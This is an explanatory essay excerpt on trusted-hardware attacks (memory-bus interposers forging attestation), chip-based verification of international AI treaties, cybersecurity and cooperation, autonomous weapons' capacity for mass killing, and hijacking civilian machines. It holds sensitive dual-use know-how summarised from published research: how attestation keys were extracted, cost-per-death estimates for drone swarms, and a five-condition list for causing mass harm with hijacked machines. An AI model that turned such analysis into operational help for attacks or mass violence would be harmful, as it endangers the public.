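
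### Attacks on trusted hardware

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that exploit the need to trust whoever houses the machine. All three use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to memory, so the interposer captures only encrypted data. But current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major common cause of the weakness. Someone who watches for long enough can work out which encrypted values stand for which real ones. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this flaw but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Changing the design allowed Intel to protect up to a terabyte.

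The Battering RAM attack uses a device that costs less than 50 euros and needs limited access to a server's motherboard, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the attack's inventors work. The device makes two memory addresses point to the same location. Intel (2025) acknowledged that this let the researchers read and write protected memory. The WireTap attack only reads memory traffic. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, it also requires physical access, its parts cost less than $1,000 second-hand, and it extracted the key an Intel server uses for attestation.

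Those two attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, which newer servers use, and affected both Intel and AMD. Schneier (2025) noted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, but that is no obstacle for a person who owns the machine. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000.

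Researchers took an attestation key from an Intel machine whose official status was fully trusted and up to date. The key let them sign false reports for any computer, including one with no protection. They also passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA AI chip in another computer as their own, and ran AI programs unprotected while appearing to pass every check.

The attacker has to open up a server only once, so that effort is part of the fixed cost F of an attack, and each additional forged report costs almost nothing. Many blockchain services accept any server that presents a valid attestation, so the attacker can buy a machine and attack it at home without breaking into anyone's building.

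Intel has indicated that no update can repair the encryption in existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attack. That position is reasonable for customers of a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and would lose business if its staff tampered with servers. After the disclosure, some blockchain services began to check that a processor is in a guarded data centre, or to accept only specific processors known to be in one. This restores much of the protection, but users must again trust a middleman.

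Guarded buildings do not stop attacks that need only software. AMD derives a signing key for each firmware version by hashing a chip's root secret repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer versions. Someone with a newer key can compute the older ones by hashing further, but can't reverse the process, so a key stolen from outdated firmware should not let an attacker pose as an updated machine. Shen and Qin defeated this protection on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP, by extracting the root secret, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. They needed control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware, but no physical access. AMD disclosed one of the flaws they used, without technical details, in 2021 and published a security notice about the new attack on that flaw in May 2026.

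### Verifying agreements about AI

Governments might accept limits on advanced AI if they could confirm that their rivals were complying. Training the most powerful systems takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and some researchers hope that the chips can supply the evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would sign a certificate for each job, showing for example that a certain model came from certain code and data. Inspectors could also test a secret model without seeing it, by running an agreed program in a trusted execution environment that outputs only a pass or a fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

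The 2025 attacks are a bigger problem for these proposals than for cloud computing, because a cloud customer trusts the owner of the building, who in a treaty is the party under inspection. A government can open its own servers in private, practise on identical machines, and spend far more than $1,000. A government may also suspect the manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page about a meeting of verification researchers, points out that attestation requires trust in the company that designed and made the chip. China would have to trust American companies, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones.

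Three months before TEE.fail, Baker and colleagues had already written that chip-based verification had severe, unsolved security problems. They cited Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's trusted hardware. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, so a serious one might force countries to replace millions of expensive chips.

One response is to build better hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to check how the owner uses the chip. An interposer would then have to get past the enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the enclosure and the secure processor as the main difficulties. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware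 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. He thinks the standard should be that hardware reveals tampering, since no chip can be expected to resist a determined state forever. International nuclear inspections work on a similar principle, but revealing tampering only helps if inspectors can examine the chips in person.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, describes a system that doesn't rely on any chip that both sides must trust. Simple devices would copy the data passing between AI chips and compute hashes of it. The inspected country would keep the data, and the inspecting country would receive only the hashes. Inspectors would later pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. They would rerun those jobs in a sealed facility that both countries monitor, and check that the results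 match. The inspected country couldn't substitute innocent data, because the hashes wouldn't match.

Random checks can deter cheating even if each one is unlikely to find anything. If inspectors re-run one job in 1,000, they have a 63 percent chance of detecting a violation that takes 1,000 jobs and a 99 percent chance of detecting one that takes 5,000. This assumes that the devices record every job and that a re-run exposes any false record. According to Cankaya, checks deter cheating when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, betraying a cooperator gains 2, so if a player who is caught loses 20, any detection chance above 10 percent is enough. The attestation schemes try to make p small by making forgery impossible, whereas random checks deter players who could cheat.

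The calculation is less clear when a check fails by accident, since a faulty memory cell or a software bug can also produce a mismatch. If inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, and if they accept every excuse, it will no longer deter cheating. Cankaya wants the two countries to agree beforehand on a procedure for investigating anomalies, but has not yet worked one out. The design also needs continuous physical monitoring of the data centre.

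Hashes and attestations cannot reveal a data centre that a government has hidden, so Baker and colleagues combine technical checks with whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. These last three would take relatively little preparation, although a government that can keep its staff loyal or frightened may defeat them.

Researchers disagree about how much verification is possible soon. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report published by the Oxford Martin School, concludes that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, are more cautious and call for further research and testing before the two countries settle on practical arrangements.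 Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own computations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely, so an agreement that depended on them would have to wait five and a half to eight years.

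## Does cooperation fail without secure computers?

Governments may have to wait years for chips that can verify a treaty, but people in different countries already buy from one another every day on computers with known flaws. This trade seems to conflict with the claim that computer security is a precondition for cooperation. The claim could mean that cooperation is impossible without secure computers. It could also mean that insecurity limits cooperation to low-stakes deals or to parties under a common authority, such as a court or a card company, or only that insecurity makes cooperation take more money or effort.

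### The case for muddling through

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko took the opposite view in the title of a 2019 essay, *Cybersecurity is not very important*. In excerpts reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019), he recalled that security experts had long promised truly secure systems and warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor" if nobody built them, but neither had arrived. He doubted that any cyberattack had hurt a large population as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017, and most of the well-known computer disasters came from ordinary bugs and operators' mistakes. He expected a serious attack eventually, but thought societies should weigh it against the other threats they face.

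In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Odlyzko also said that standard precautions would have prevented most of the damaging attacks. Organisations had known about these precautions for decades and not taken them, so he concluded that security could not have mattered much. This follows only if whoever skips a precaution also bears the loss. The makers of the webcams that an attacker used against Dyn did not bear the loss from that attack, so their neglect is poor evidence about whether better security was worth paying for.

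Odlyzko's explanation of why the harm stayed small is more convincing. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), he argued that online dealings are tied to laws, lawyers, physical objects and personal relationships. A criminal who breaks into an account leaves traces, and a large theft needs helpers to launder the money, who make mistakes. Good security therefore doesn't have to be perfect. In *Economics, psychology, and sociology of security* (2003), he had compared it to speed bumps because it slows attacks down until other protections can work.

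Odlyzko's favourite example is the fax. Anyone can copy a signature from one document to another, and the copying will not be visible on the fax. Businesses relied on faxed signatures anyway, because a fax usually came with phone calls, meetings and bank transfers that could expose a forgery. But Odlyzko noted that people did not use faxes for final contracts of substantial value, such as those for buying a house. Insecurity did limit the value of the deals people would make by fax, though they still completed larger deals by slower means.

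Odlyzko adds that strict security can get in the way of cooperation. A good secretary knows when it is safe to sign for the boss. He cited anecdotal evidence that managers in paperless offices usually gave their secretaries their passwords, which defeated the system's security. Object capabilities are meant for this situation, since a manager could give a secretary a token that covers only routine letters. Odlyzko doubted that any such scheme could be both secure and flexible enough, because people cannot list in advance everything they would want a trusted assistant to do.

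### What fraud costs

Institutions make up for insecure computers in card payments, so a customer and a shop can trade without having to trust each other's computers. A customer who finds a fraudulent charge can usually have it reversed. The customer's bank may then recover the money from the shop's bank, and the banks and shops spread their losses over fees and prices.

Losses to payment fraud are small compared with the value of payments. Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) reports that fraud cost the world's card industry $33.41 billion in 2024, on $51.92 trillion of payments and withdrawals. That is 6.43 cents per $100, down from 6.58 cents the year before. The United States accounted for 26 percent of the volume but 42 percent of the losses, or about 10 cents per $100, twice the rate elsewhere. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment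 fraud* (2025) puts fraud in the European Economic Area at about €2 per €100,000 across all the types of payment it covers. These figures rule out the claim that cooperation is impossible without secure computers.

Payments across borders are a rough test of whether cooperation needs a common authority. In the financial year 2025, Australians lost A$10.75 to fraud for every A$1,000 they spent online with overseas merchants, compared with 75 cents domestically, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*. Purchases from overseas merchants made up 3 percent of card spending and 52 percent of card fraud. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) gives a 17-fold difference for cross-border card payments in Europe. Weaker authority abroad may explain part of the gap, but so may weaker checks on who is paying. The trade continues despite the fraud, partly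 because the card networks are an authority across borders.

The Australian figures also show how fraud losses can stop trade. Suppose a shop makes a profit of $50 on every $1,000 of sales and bears all the fraud itself. It loses 1.5 percent of its profit at the domestic fraud rate and about a fifth at the overseas rate. If its profit were only $10 per $1,000, overseas fraud would consume all of it, and the shop would stop selling abroad.

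Cybercrime as a whole is harder to measure. Americans reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI in 2025, up 26 percent in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). That is about 0.07 percent of a roughly $30 trillion economy. But most victims never report the crime, and TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) puts the true figure about seven times as high, or 0.5 percent of the economy. Estimates for scams are even less certain. An Associated Press investigation, published in Fortune as *'What a fool I was'* (2026), compared $15.9 billion in reported losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

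Better software would not have prevented most of the reported losses. Fraud accounted for 85 percent of them, and a secure computer does not stop its owner from sending money to a swindler. A brochure from IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, lists investment fraud as the largest category, at $8.6 billion. The two data breach categories totalled about $1.7 billion. Reported card and cheque fraud came to only $282 million, although Nilson's figures imply that card fraud in the United States cost about $14 billion the year before. Most victims of card fraud probably complain to their bank, get a refund and never contact the FBI.

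Institutions do not absorb all losses from fraud, however, and a person can lose a pension even when the average fraud rate is low. According to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*, Europeans lost €2.2 billion to fraudulent credit transfers that year, and users bore about 85 percent of that, mainly because criminals had tricked them into making the payments themselves.

Fraud figures also leave out much of the cost of insecurity. Schneier (2019), in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, reported a speaker's conclusion that people spend more on defending against cybercrime than they lose to it. The figures also omit deals that nobody made. A small manufacturer that refuses all foreign orders for fear of fraud loses business, but that loss isn't counted as fraud. The low fraud rate is therefore good evidence that a great deal of cooperation survives on insecure computers, but we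 can't infer much from it about how much more cooperation secure computers might allow.

### Losses nobody can refund

Schneier accepted Odlyzko's point about the past but not about the future. In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Schneier (2019) replied that once computers run physical machines without supervision, people's lives will depend on computer security, not only their data. He had first made this point two months earlier, in *Why Internet Security Is So Bad* (2019). Security failures that kill people cannot be reversed the way a bank can reverse a payment.

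Irreversible harm does not by itself stop people from cooperating. In 2003 Odlyzko pointed out that Americans tolerated about 42,000 road deaths a year and would not accept a drastic cut in speed limits to prevent them. Drivers share the road with strangers who could kill them, and insurers can price the risk because crashes are mostly independent. A class break in cars, where one flaw lets an attacker compromise every car that has it, would remove that independence.

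Rival states are a harder case. If one country disarms because a computer falsely reported that its rival had done the same, and the rival then invades, no insurer can restore its losses and no court can order the invader to leave. By the previous section's calculation, a cooperator can accept less doubt as the loss from betrayal grows relative to the gain. Odlyzko did not mean his argument to cover such cases, and in the *Communications of the ACM* interview he left massive attacks to armed forces, intelligence agencies, deterrence and international cooperation. Deterrence can partly replace an insurer, but it works badly when the victim cannot tell who attacked or is too weak afterwards to respond.

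Rival states made agreements before secure computers were available to enforce them. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles in the 1970s and 1980s and checked compliance with satellites and, later, inspectors. Programs are easier to hide than missiles because they can be copied onto a drive that fits in a pocket. Insecure computers are therefore a greater obstacle to agreements about software than to agreements about missiles.

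### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent discovery tests Odlyzko's argument at a deeper level than card fraud does. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so programmers cannot remove them by correcting a line of code. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

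OpenAI and Anthropic said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. The next day, Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" was imminent.

The remedy is to move to *post-quantum* standards, which NIST adopted to withstand future quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics and do not have the weaknesses. The US government called for a faster move on 2 December, and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier.

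Odlyzko had considered a similar case in 2010, involving RSA, a widely used form of cryptography that depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. He wrote that someone who factored such a number could cause unlimited havoc only if online dealings were cut off from the rest of human life. The calm reaction in December is consistent with this but doesn't prove much, because the discoverers kept their methods to themselves, and nobody has yet seen what happens when criminals can use such a weakness freely.

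The response also differed from the gradual patching that Odlyzko had described. Institutions helped, as the companies informed the government, restricted access to the findings and agreed on what to disclose, but they did this to gain time to replace the cryptography. No one proposed keeping the weak algorithms and relying on refunds.

### If nobody could trust a digital signature

A *digital signature* is a number computed from a document and a secret key. Anyone can check it with a matching public key, but producing it without the secret key should take longer than any forger can wait. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether their findings affect signatures. But suppose forging any digital signature became easy and no replacement was ready.

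Most contracts would survive, because a court can decide whether a sale took place from emails, deliveries, payments and witnesses. House buyers can sign on paper in front of a notary. A bank and its customer can recognise each other with a secret key they already share, which needs no public-key signature, and two firms that trade regularly can exchange such a key in person. These arrangements all depend on an existing relationship or an institution that both sides accept.

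Dealings between strangers would suffer more. Before a shopper enters a card number, the browser checks a signed certificate to confirm that the website belongs to the shop. An impostor who could forge certificates and intercept the connection could pose as the shop. Refunds might keep small purchases going for a while, despite more fraud. Shoppers would probably retreat to a few large platforms with which they already shared a key, so trade would continue, but middlemen would have more power.

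Phones and computers normally install a software update only if it carries the maker's digital signature. Someone who could forge that signature could send a malicious update to every device of the same type, and the maker would have no trustworthy way to send a repair over the same channel. Technicians might have to visit the machines one by one, as they did with the Saflok locks. The new standards therefore have to be in place before forgery becomes easy, while devices can still use the old signatures to verify the update that replaces them.

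Without secure computers, a blockchain would stop working as intended, because its software treats whoever can produce the right signature as the owner. The people who run it could agree to restore stolen funds, as Ethereum's users did after The DAO was hacked, but they would need some other proof of ownership. Remote attestation would fail too, since a false report would look exactly like a true one. Cankaya's proposal for inspecting AI data centres would be more reliable, because it uses hashes, repeated calculations and devices that both countries can watch. Rival governments would still have satellites, inspectors and informants.

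Secure computers are therefore not a precondition for cooperation in general. In most commerce, insecurity adds a cost, which prevents a deal only when it exceeds what the deal is worth. The strict claim that cooperation requires secure computers holds for parties who would lose far more from betrayal than they would gain from cooperating, cannot undo the loss, and have no court or insurer to compensate them. If they rely on software to check that the other side is keeping its word, that software must be secure. Otherwise they must find evidence that doesn't depend on it, or give up the agreement.

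## Why automation makes mass killing easier

The argument for limiting automated weapons starts from the claim that automation makes it possible to kill many people without needing many willing killers. Massacres have usually required a lot of people to carry them out. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, around 200,000 people took part in killing at least half a million, often with machetes and clubs. The organisers needed roughly one killer for every two or three victims, and had to persuade or frighten each killer into taking part.

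### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone has sent it out. With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the camera feed and chooses the targets.

Software can do a lot in a piloted weapon without making it autonomous. In November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, with a machine gun controlled by an operator more than 1,000 miles away. Software reportedly corrected the aim for a delay of over a second and a half (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*).

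Some automatic defences count as autonomous weapons. Dozens of navies have guns that detect incoming missiles and fire at them, because a sailor would be too slow. These guns have caused little controversy, since they shoot at missiles over open water, where there are few bystanders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against autonomous weapons that target people, therefore distinguishes autonomous weapons by what they attack. Its essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, whose argument Maas and colleagues credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes weapons that attack crewed military vehicles as less worrying, because their targets are more likely to be legitimate.

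Some weapons can be switched from human control to autonomous operation by changing a setting. For example, a sentry gun that South Korea briefly deployed on its border with North Korea had an optional autonomous mode. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed weapon systems able to attack targets without an operator, though the survey counted weapons with this capability and did not measure how armies used them.

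It is also hard to establish what happened in a particular attack. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya described drones that hunted down retreating soldiers and needed no data link to an operator. The Foresight Institute chapter on physical threats states as fact that no human controlled a 2020 strike there. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, write only that autonomous weapons "may" have been used in combat for the first time, which fits the evidence better.

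### Fewer attackers for each victim

The price of ammunition has seldom limited mass killing. In the comments on Kyle Bogosian's defence of autonomous weapons on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person pointed out that a bullet can already kill someone for 25 cents. Another replied that most of the cost of shooting someone is labour.

Automation reduces the number of people needed to kill on a large scale. Jones (2021) explains in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* that an army with twice as many guns can't do twice as much harm unless it also recruits twice as many soldiers. A single person could activate a swarm of autonomous weapons, so the harm depends on how many weapons the attacker has.

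Remote piloting keeps attackers safe but saves less labour than automation does, because a pilot usually has to concentrate on one drone at a time. If each pilot made ten attacks a day, and half of them killed one person each, a commander who wanted to kill 100,000 people in ten days would need 2,000 pilots. If software chose the targets, the number of pilots would no longer limit the number of attacks.

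People would still have to build, move and maintain the machines, but they could do this work months in advance, without knowing what the machines would be used for.

### Orders that nobody can refuse

Human attackers also have to be willing to kill. The Foresight chapter says the Nuremberg trials and the public reaction to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments helped create a norm that people must refuse illegitimate orders. In those experiments, many volunteers obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. The chapter calls human reluctance "friction" and predicts that governments will deploy automated enforcement before anyone knows how to build similar friction into it.

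The chapter recounts two Cold War incidents that show how much one person's refusal can matter. In 1983, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a warning system that had falsely detected five American missiles. In 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Vasili Arkhipov vetoed his submarine captain's decision to use nuclear weapons against American ships.

Bogosian doubts that soldiers deliberate much about killing. In an artillery unit, an observer requests fire, a separate team checks the coordinates, and the gun crew fires, but nobody considers whether the killing is right. If so, automation would replace one impersonal system with another. Milgram's results and the Rwandan genocide support the view that people often comply.

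The effect of refusal depends on how the work is organised. Suppose an order must pass through five people, and each has a 10 percent chance of blocking it. It gets through with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 percent, so a group of mostly obedient people would still often stop it. But if 1,000 soldiers act separately and 10 percent refuse, the commander still has 900. Refusal is therefore a stronger check on a missile launch than on a massacre by many small groups, unless refusals spread, but full automation removes the check in both cases.

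Bogosian expects that a machine able to reason about military rules would be as sceptical of unlawful orders as a soldier. But the Future of Life Institute essay points out that a weapon able to disobey its user may become uncontrollable, while one that can't removes a barrier to atrocities.

Engineers can also refuse to build such machines. According to the Foresight chapter, Google and some other large companies responded to activism by agreeing not to help governments build autonomous military drones. But unlike a soldier, who can see the people in front of the gun, an engineer has to guess how someone will use the machine.

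### "Small kills all"

The Foresight chapter uses the phrase "small kills all" for a trend in which fewer people can cause ever greater destruction. It applies the idea to robots, engineered diseases and future nanotechnology, and contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which require a large programme and special materials. The robots need not be built as weapons, since a hacker might take over ordinary cars.

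Wider access to the means of mass killing increases the danger even if people become no more malicious. Suppose one person in 100 million wants to commit mass murder on a global scale, which is 80 people out of 8 billion. If one person in 10,000 can obtain the means, the expected number of people with both the wish and the means is 0.008. If one person in ten can obtain them, the expected number is eight.

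"Small kills all" describes engineered diseases better than drones, because a disease copies itself while every drone has to be made in a factory. Maas and colleagues think a terrorist group would be unlikely to manage a drone attack on a global scale, and would find it hard to prepare one undetected. A small group might kill many people with drones, but killing millions would take something like a state's industry, unless the group could take over machines that others had already built.

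### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which terrorists attack crowds with tiny autonomous drones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who appears in the film, has argued that such weapons can cause mass destruction because an attacker can launch as many as they can afford. Aguirre similarly defines a weapon of mass destruction as one through which a single person can directly cause many deaths with very little support from others. A large swarm of drones that hunt people would meet this definition, whereas rifles do not because mass killing with them takes an army.

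Zachary Kallenborn, a drone swarm researcher, also classifies armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, and Whittlestone and Clarke find the case strong. In a passage that Maas and colleagues quote, Kallenborn judged that swarms could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people. He thought swarms were unlikely to match most other major nuclear weapons.

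Aguirre expects governments to be more willing to use swarms than nuclear weapons, because swarms leave buildings standing and can target particular people. A responsible army could use that ability to spare children and the wounded, but another attacker could use it to kill members of an ethnic group, and might find the killing easier to justify because it was selective.

Maas and colleagues apply a stricter test, asking whether swarms could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least one million deaths across several regions within minutes to several years. They conclude that swarms are unlikely to reach that level in the near future, because swarms are costly, production is limited, and states already have other weapons. This is compatible with most of what Aguirre and Kallenborn claim, since an attack that killed 100,000 people in one city would be mass destruction by any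 ordinary standard but would not meet this definition of a global catastrophe.

### What the cost estimates assume

Aguirre suggests that mass production could bring the price of a small autonomous weapon down to $100. He assumes that half the weapons succeed, each killing one person, and that delivery doubles the cost. These assumptions give a cost of $100 × 2 / 0.5 = $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths.

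The result depends heavily on the price and the success rate, so the table varies both and keeps Aguirre's doubling for delivery. The first row is his estimate, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Price per weapon | Share that succeed | Weapons for 100,000 deaths | Cost per death | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 2 | 200,000 | $400 | $40 million |
| $500 | 1 in 2 | 200,000 | $2,000 | $200 million |
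| $100 | 1 in 20 | 2 million | $4,000 | $400 million |
| $500 | 1 in 20 | 2 million | $20,000 | $2 billion |

The success rate is the more doubtful assumption, because nobody has carried out such an attack. People would be unprepared for the first weapons, but they would then take shelter and defenders would respond, so the rate would probably fall as the attack went on.

Nuclear weapons cost little per death for a state that already has them. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. Aguirre's essay puts the deaths from a 100-kiloton strike on San Francisco at about 200,000. If a North Korean warhead killed that many people, it would cost $90 to $265 per death, somewhat less than Aguirre's swarm. But a country has to spend billions on development before it has its first warhead, and it needs materials that other governments control. Swarms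 would therefore appeal most to states and groups without nuclear weapons.

Maas and colleagues also cite a 1969 UN study that put the cost of causing civilian casualties at $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological weapons. These figures are hard to compare with Aguirre's $400 because they are per square kilometre rather than per death, and prices have risen about ninefold since 1969.

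According to Maas and colleagues, the researcher Alexey Turchin suggested that drones would have to be much cheaper, at less than $1 each, before fleets large enough for a global catastrophe became viable. If Aguirre's other assumptions hold, killing a million people would not require drones that cheap, since at $400 per death it would cost $400 million, which many governments could afford. Turchin also thought that swarms would become a catastrophic risk only if defences lagged behind and armies accepted swarms as a strategic weapon.

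### Drone production and the war in Ukraine

The argument about production limits is much less convincing now than when it was made. Maas and colleagues relied partly on a 2019 forecast that militaries worldwide would buy just over 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones in the following decade, but they warned that a motivated state might produce far more.

Ukraine has since done so. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported in July that President Volodymyr Zelensky wanted to double that output to 20 million. The comparison with the forecast is rough, because Ukraine's total includes small, cheap drones and some that carry no weapon. But that total also exceeds the 9.6 million consumer drones that Maas and colleagues expected the whole world to buy in 2030.

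Drone production is still growing quickly. By October 2026, Ukraine's defence procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and had ordered 5.5 times as many (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Deliveries therefore rose by about 270 percent, not the 370 percent in the headline.

At Aguirre's success rate, killing a million people would take two million weapons, or about ten weeks of Ukraine's drone output. At a success rate of 1 in 20, it would take 20 million, which is Zelensky's target for one year. Factories can evidently make enough small drones, but most of the drones they make are not autonomous and could not carry out the attack Aguirre describes.

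Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told The New York Times in early 2025 that drones accounted for about 70 percent of casualties on both sides of the war in Ukraine. This is a wartime estimate from one official and is difficult to check.

We can learn little from these casualties about what happens when software replaces the pilots, because most attack drones in Ukraine still need a pilot's time and willingness. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armies have in select cases used drones that strike independently, but have not introduced them widely. The war shows that drones have become cheap and plentiful, but the saving in labour that would turn them into weapons of mass destruction is still mostly a prediction.

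### Could autonomous weapons save lives?

Bogosian's main defence of autonomous weapons is that machines would be lost instead of soldiers. If half the people killed in wars are civilians, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the deaths in each war. Wars would have to become more than twice as common for total deaths to rise. Bogosian modelled the difference between how much governments mind losing soldiers and how much they mind losing machines. Robots increased total casualties only if this difference made up more than a third of the total cost of war. He concluded that robots could either raise or lower total casualties.

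Bogosian adds that a ban might achieve little, because governments could protect their soldiers just as well with remotely piloted machines. Those machines would protect soldiers equally well, but they still need many willing operators. His calculation concerns wars between armies, so it has little bearing on a deliberate massacre of civilians, where the attacker may lose hardly any soldiers anyway.

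Aguirre replies that even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh the soldiers' lives saved. He assumes that such a war would kill 1 billion to 7 billion people, and that its probability over the next few decades is between 0.5 and 20 percent. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth of its value, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and about 140 million.

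The calculation depends on whether autonomous weapons would raise the risk at all. Aguirre expects opposing systems to react to each other too fast for people to intervene. Jones cites a wargame at the research organisation RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, though a wargame is weak evidence about real governments. Bogosian expects autonomous weapons to make escalation less likely in a tense situation, because a country can accept payment for a lost machine more easily than for a dead soldier. Maas and colleagues think the use of AI in and around nuclear weapons has more potential to cause a global catastrophe than swarms do.

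### The Geneva talks and the Pentagon's new command

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but left open whether it will be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that people could also view it less favourably.

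Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the overnight bargaining that led to the choice of verb. Magnus Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. At about two in the morning, a weaker draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the draft contained neither. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening the text.

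Compliance with even a binding treaty would be hard to verify, because inspectors can't tell from the outside whether a drone's software requires a pilot's approval, and an army could change that software after the inspectors left.

The United States is reorganising its forces around uncrewed machines. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up their adoption across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Despite its name, the command will also cover piloted drones, which do not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

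A Pentagon memo of 30 November says that the Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and is asking Congress for the necessary legislation. If Congress doesn't act, the memo says, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers to the command. The command would then start work about a year before the drafters in Geneva are due to finish.

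## Taking over civilian machines and using them as weapons

An attacker who wants automated weapons may not need to build them, because other people already own millions of machines that software can move. The Foresight Institute chapter on physical threats notes that companies build self-driving cars on insecure operating systems. If adversaries took over millions of these cars and drove them into crowds at high speed, the cars would become "lethal land-based drones".

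Researchers have hijacked cars and robots many times, so that part of the scenario is realistic, but killing on a large scale takes much more than one hijacked machine.

### Five conditions for mass harm

Someone who wanted to kill hundreds of people with other people's machines would normally need five things:

1. Remote access: the attacker can take control without touching each machine.
2. A shared flaw: one vulnerability opens many machines, as in a class break.
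3. Simultaneous action: many machines act before anyone has time to respond.
4. Physical force: the machines are heavy or fast enough to kill.
5. No independent override: nothing outside the hijacked software, such as a driver with a mechanical brake, can stop them.

Most household gadgets lack the force to do serious harm. Sammy Azdoufal gained remote access to nearly 7,000 robot vacuums through a single fault, but a robot vacuum can do little more than trip someone. A stolen lorry has enough force, but a thief can drive only one at a time. These requirements have exceptions. For example, an employee who planted malicious code at the factory would not need remote access.

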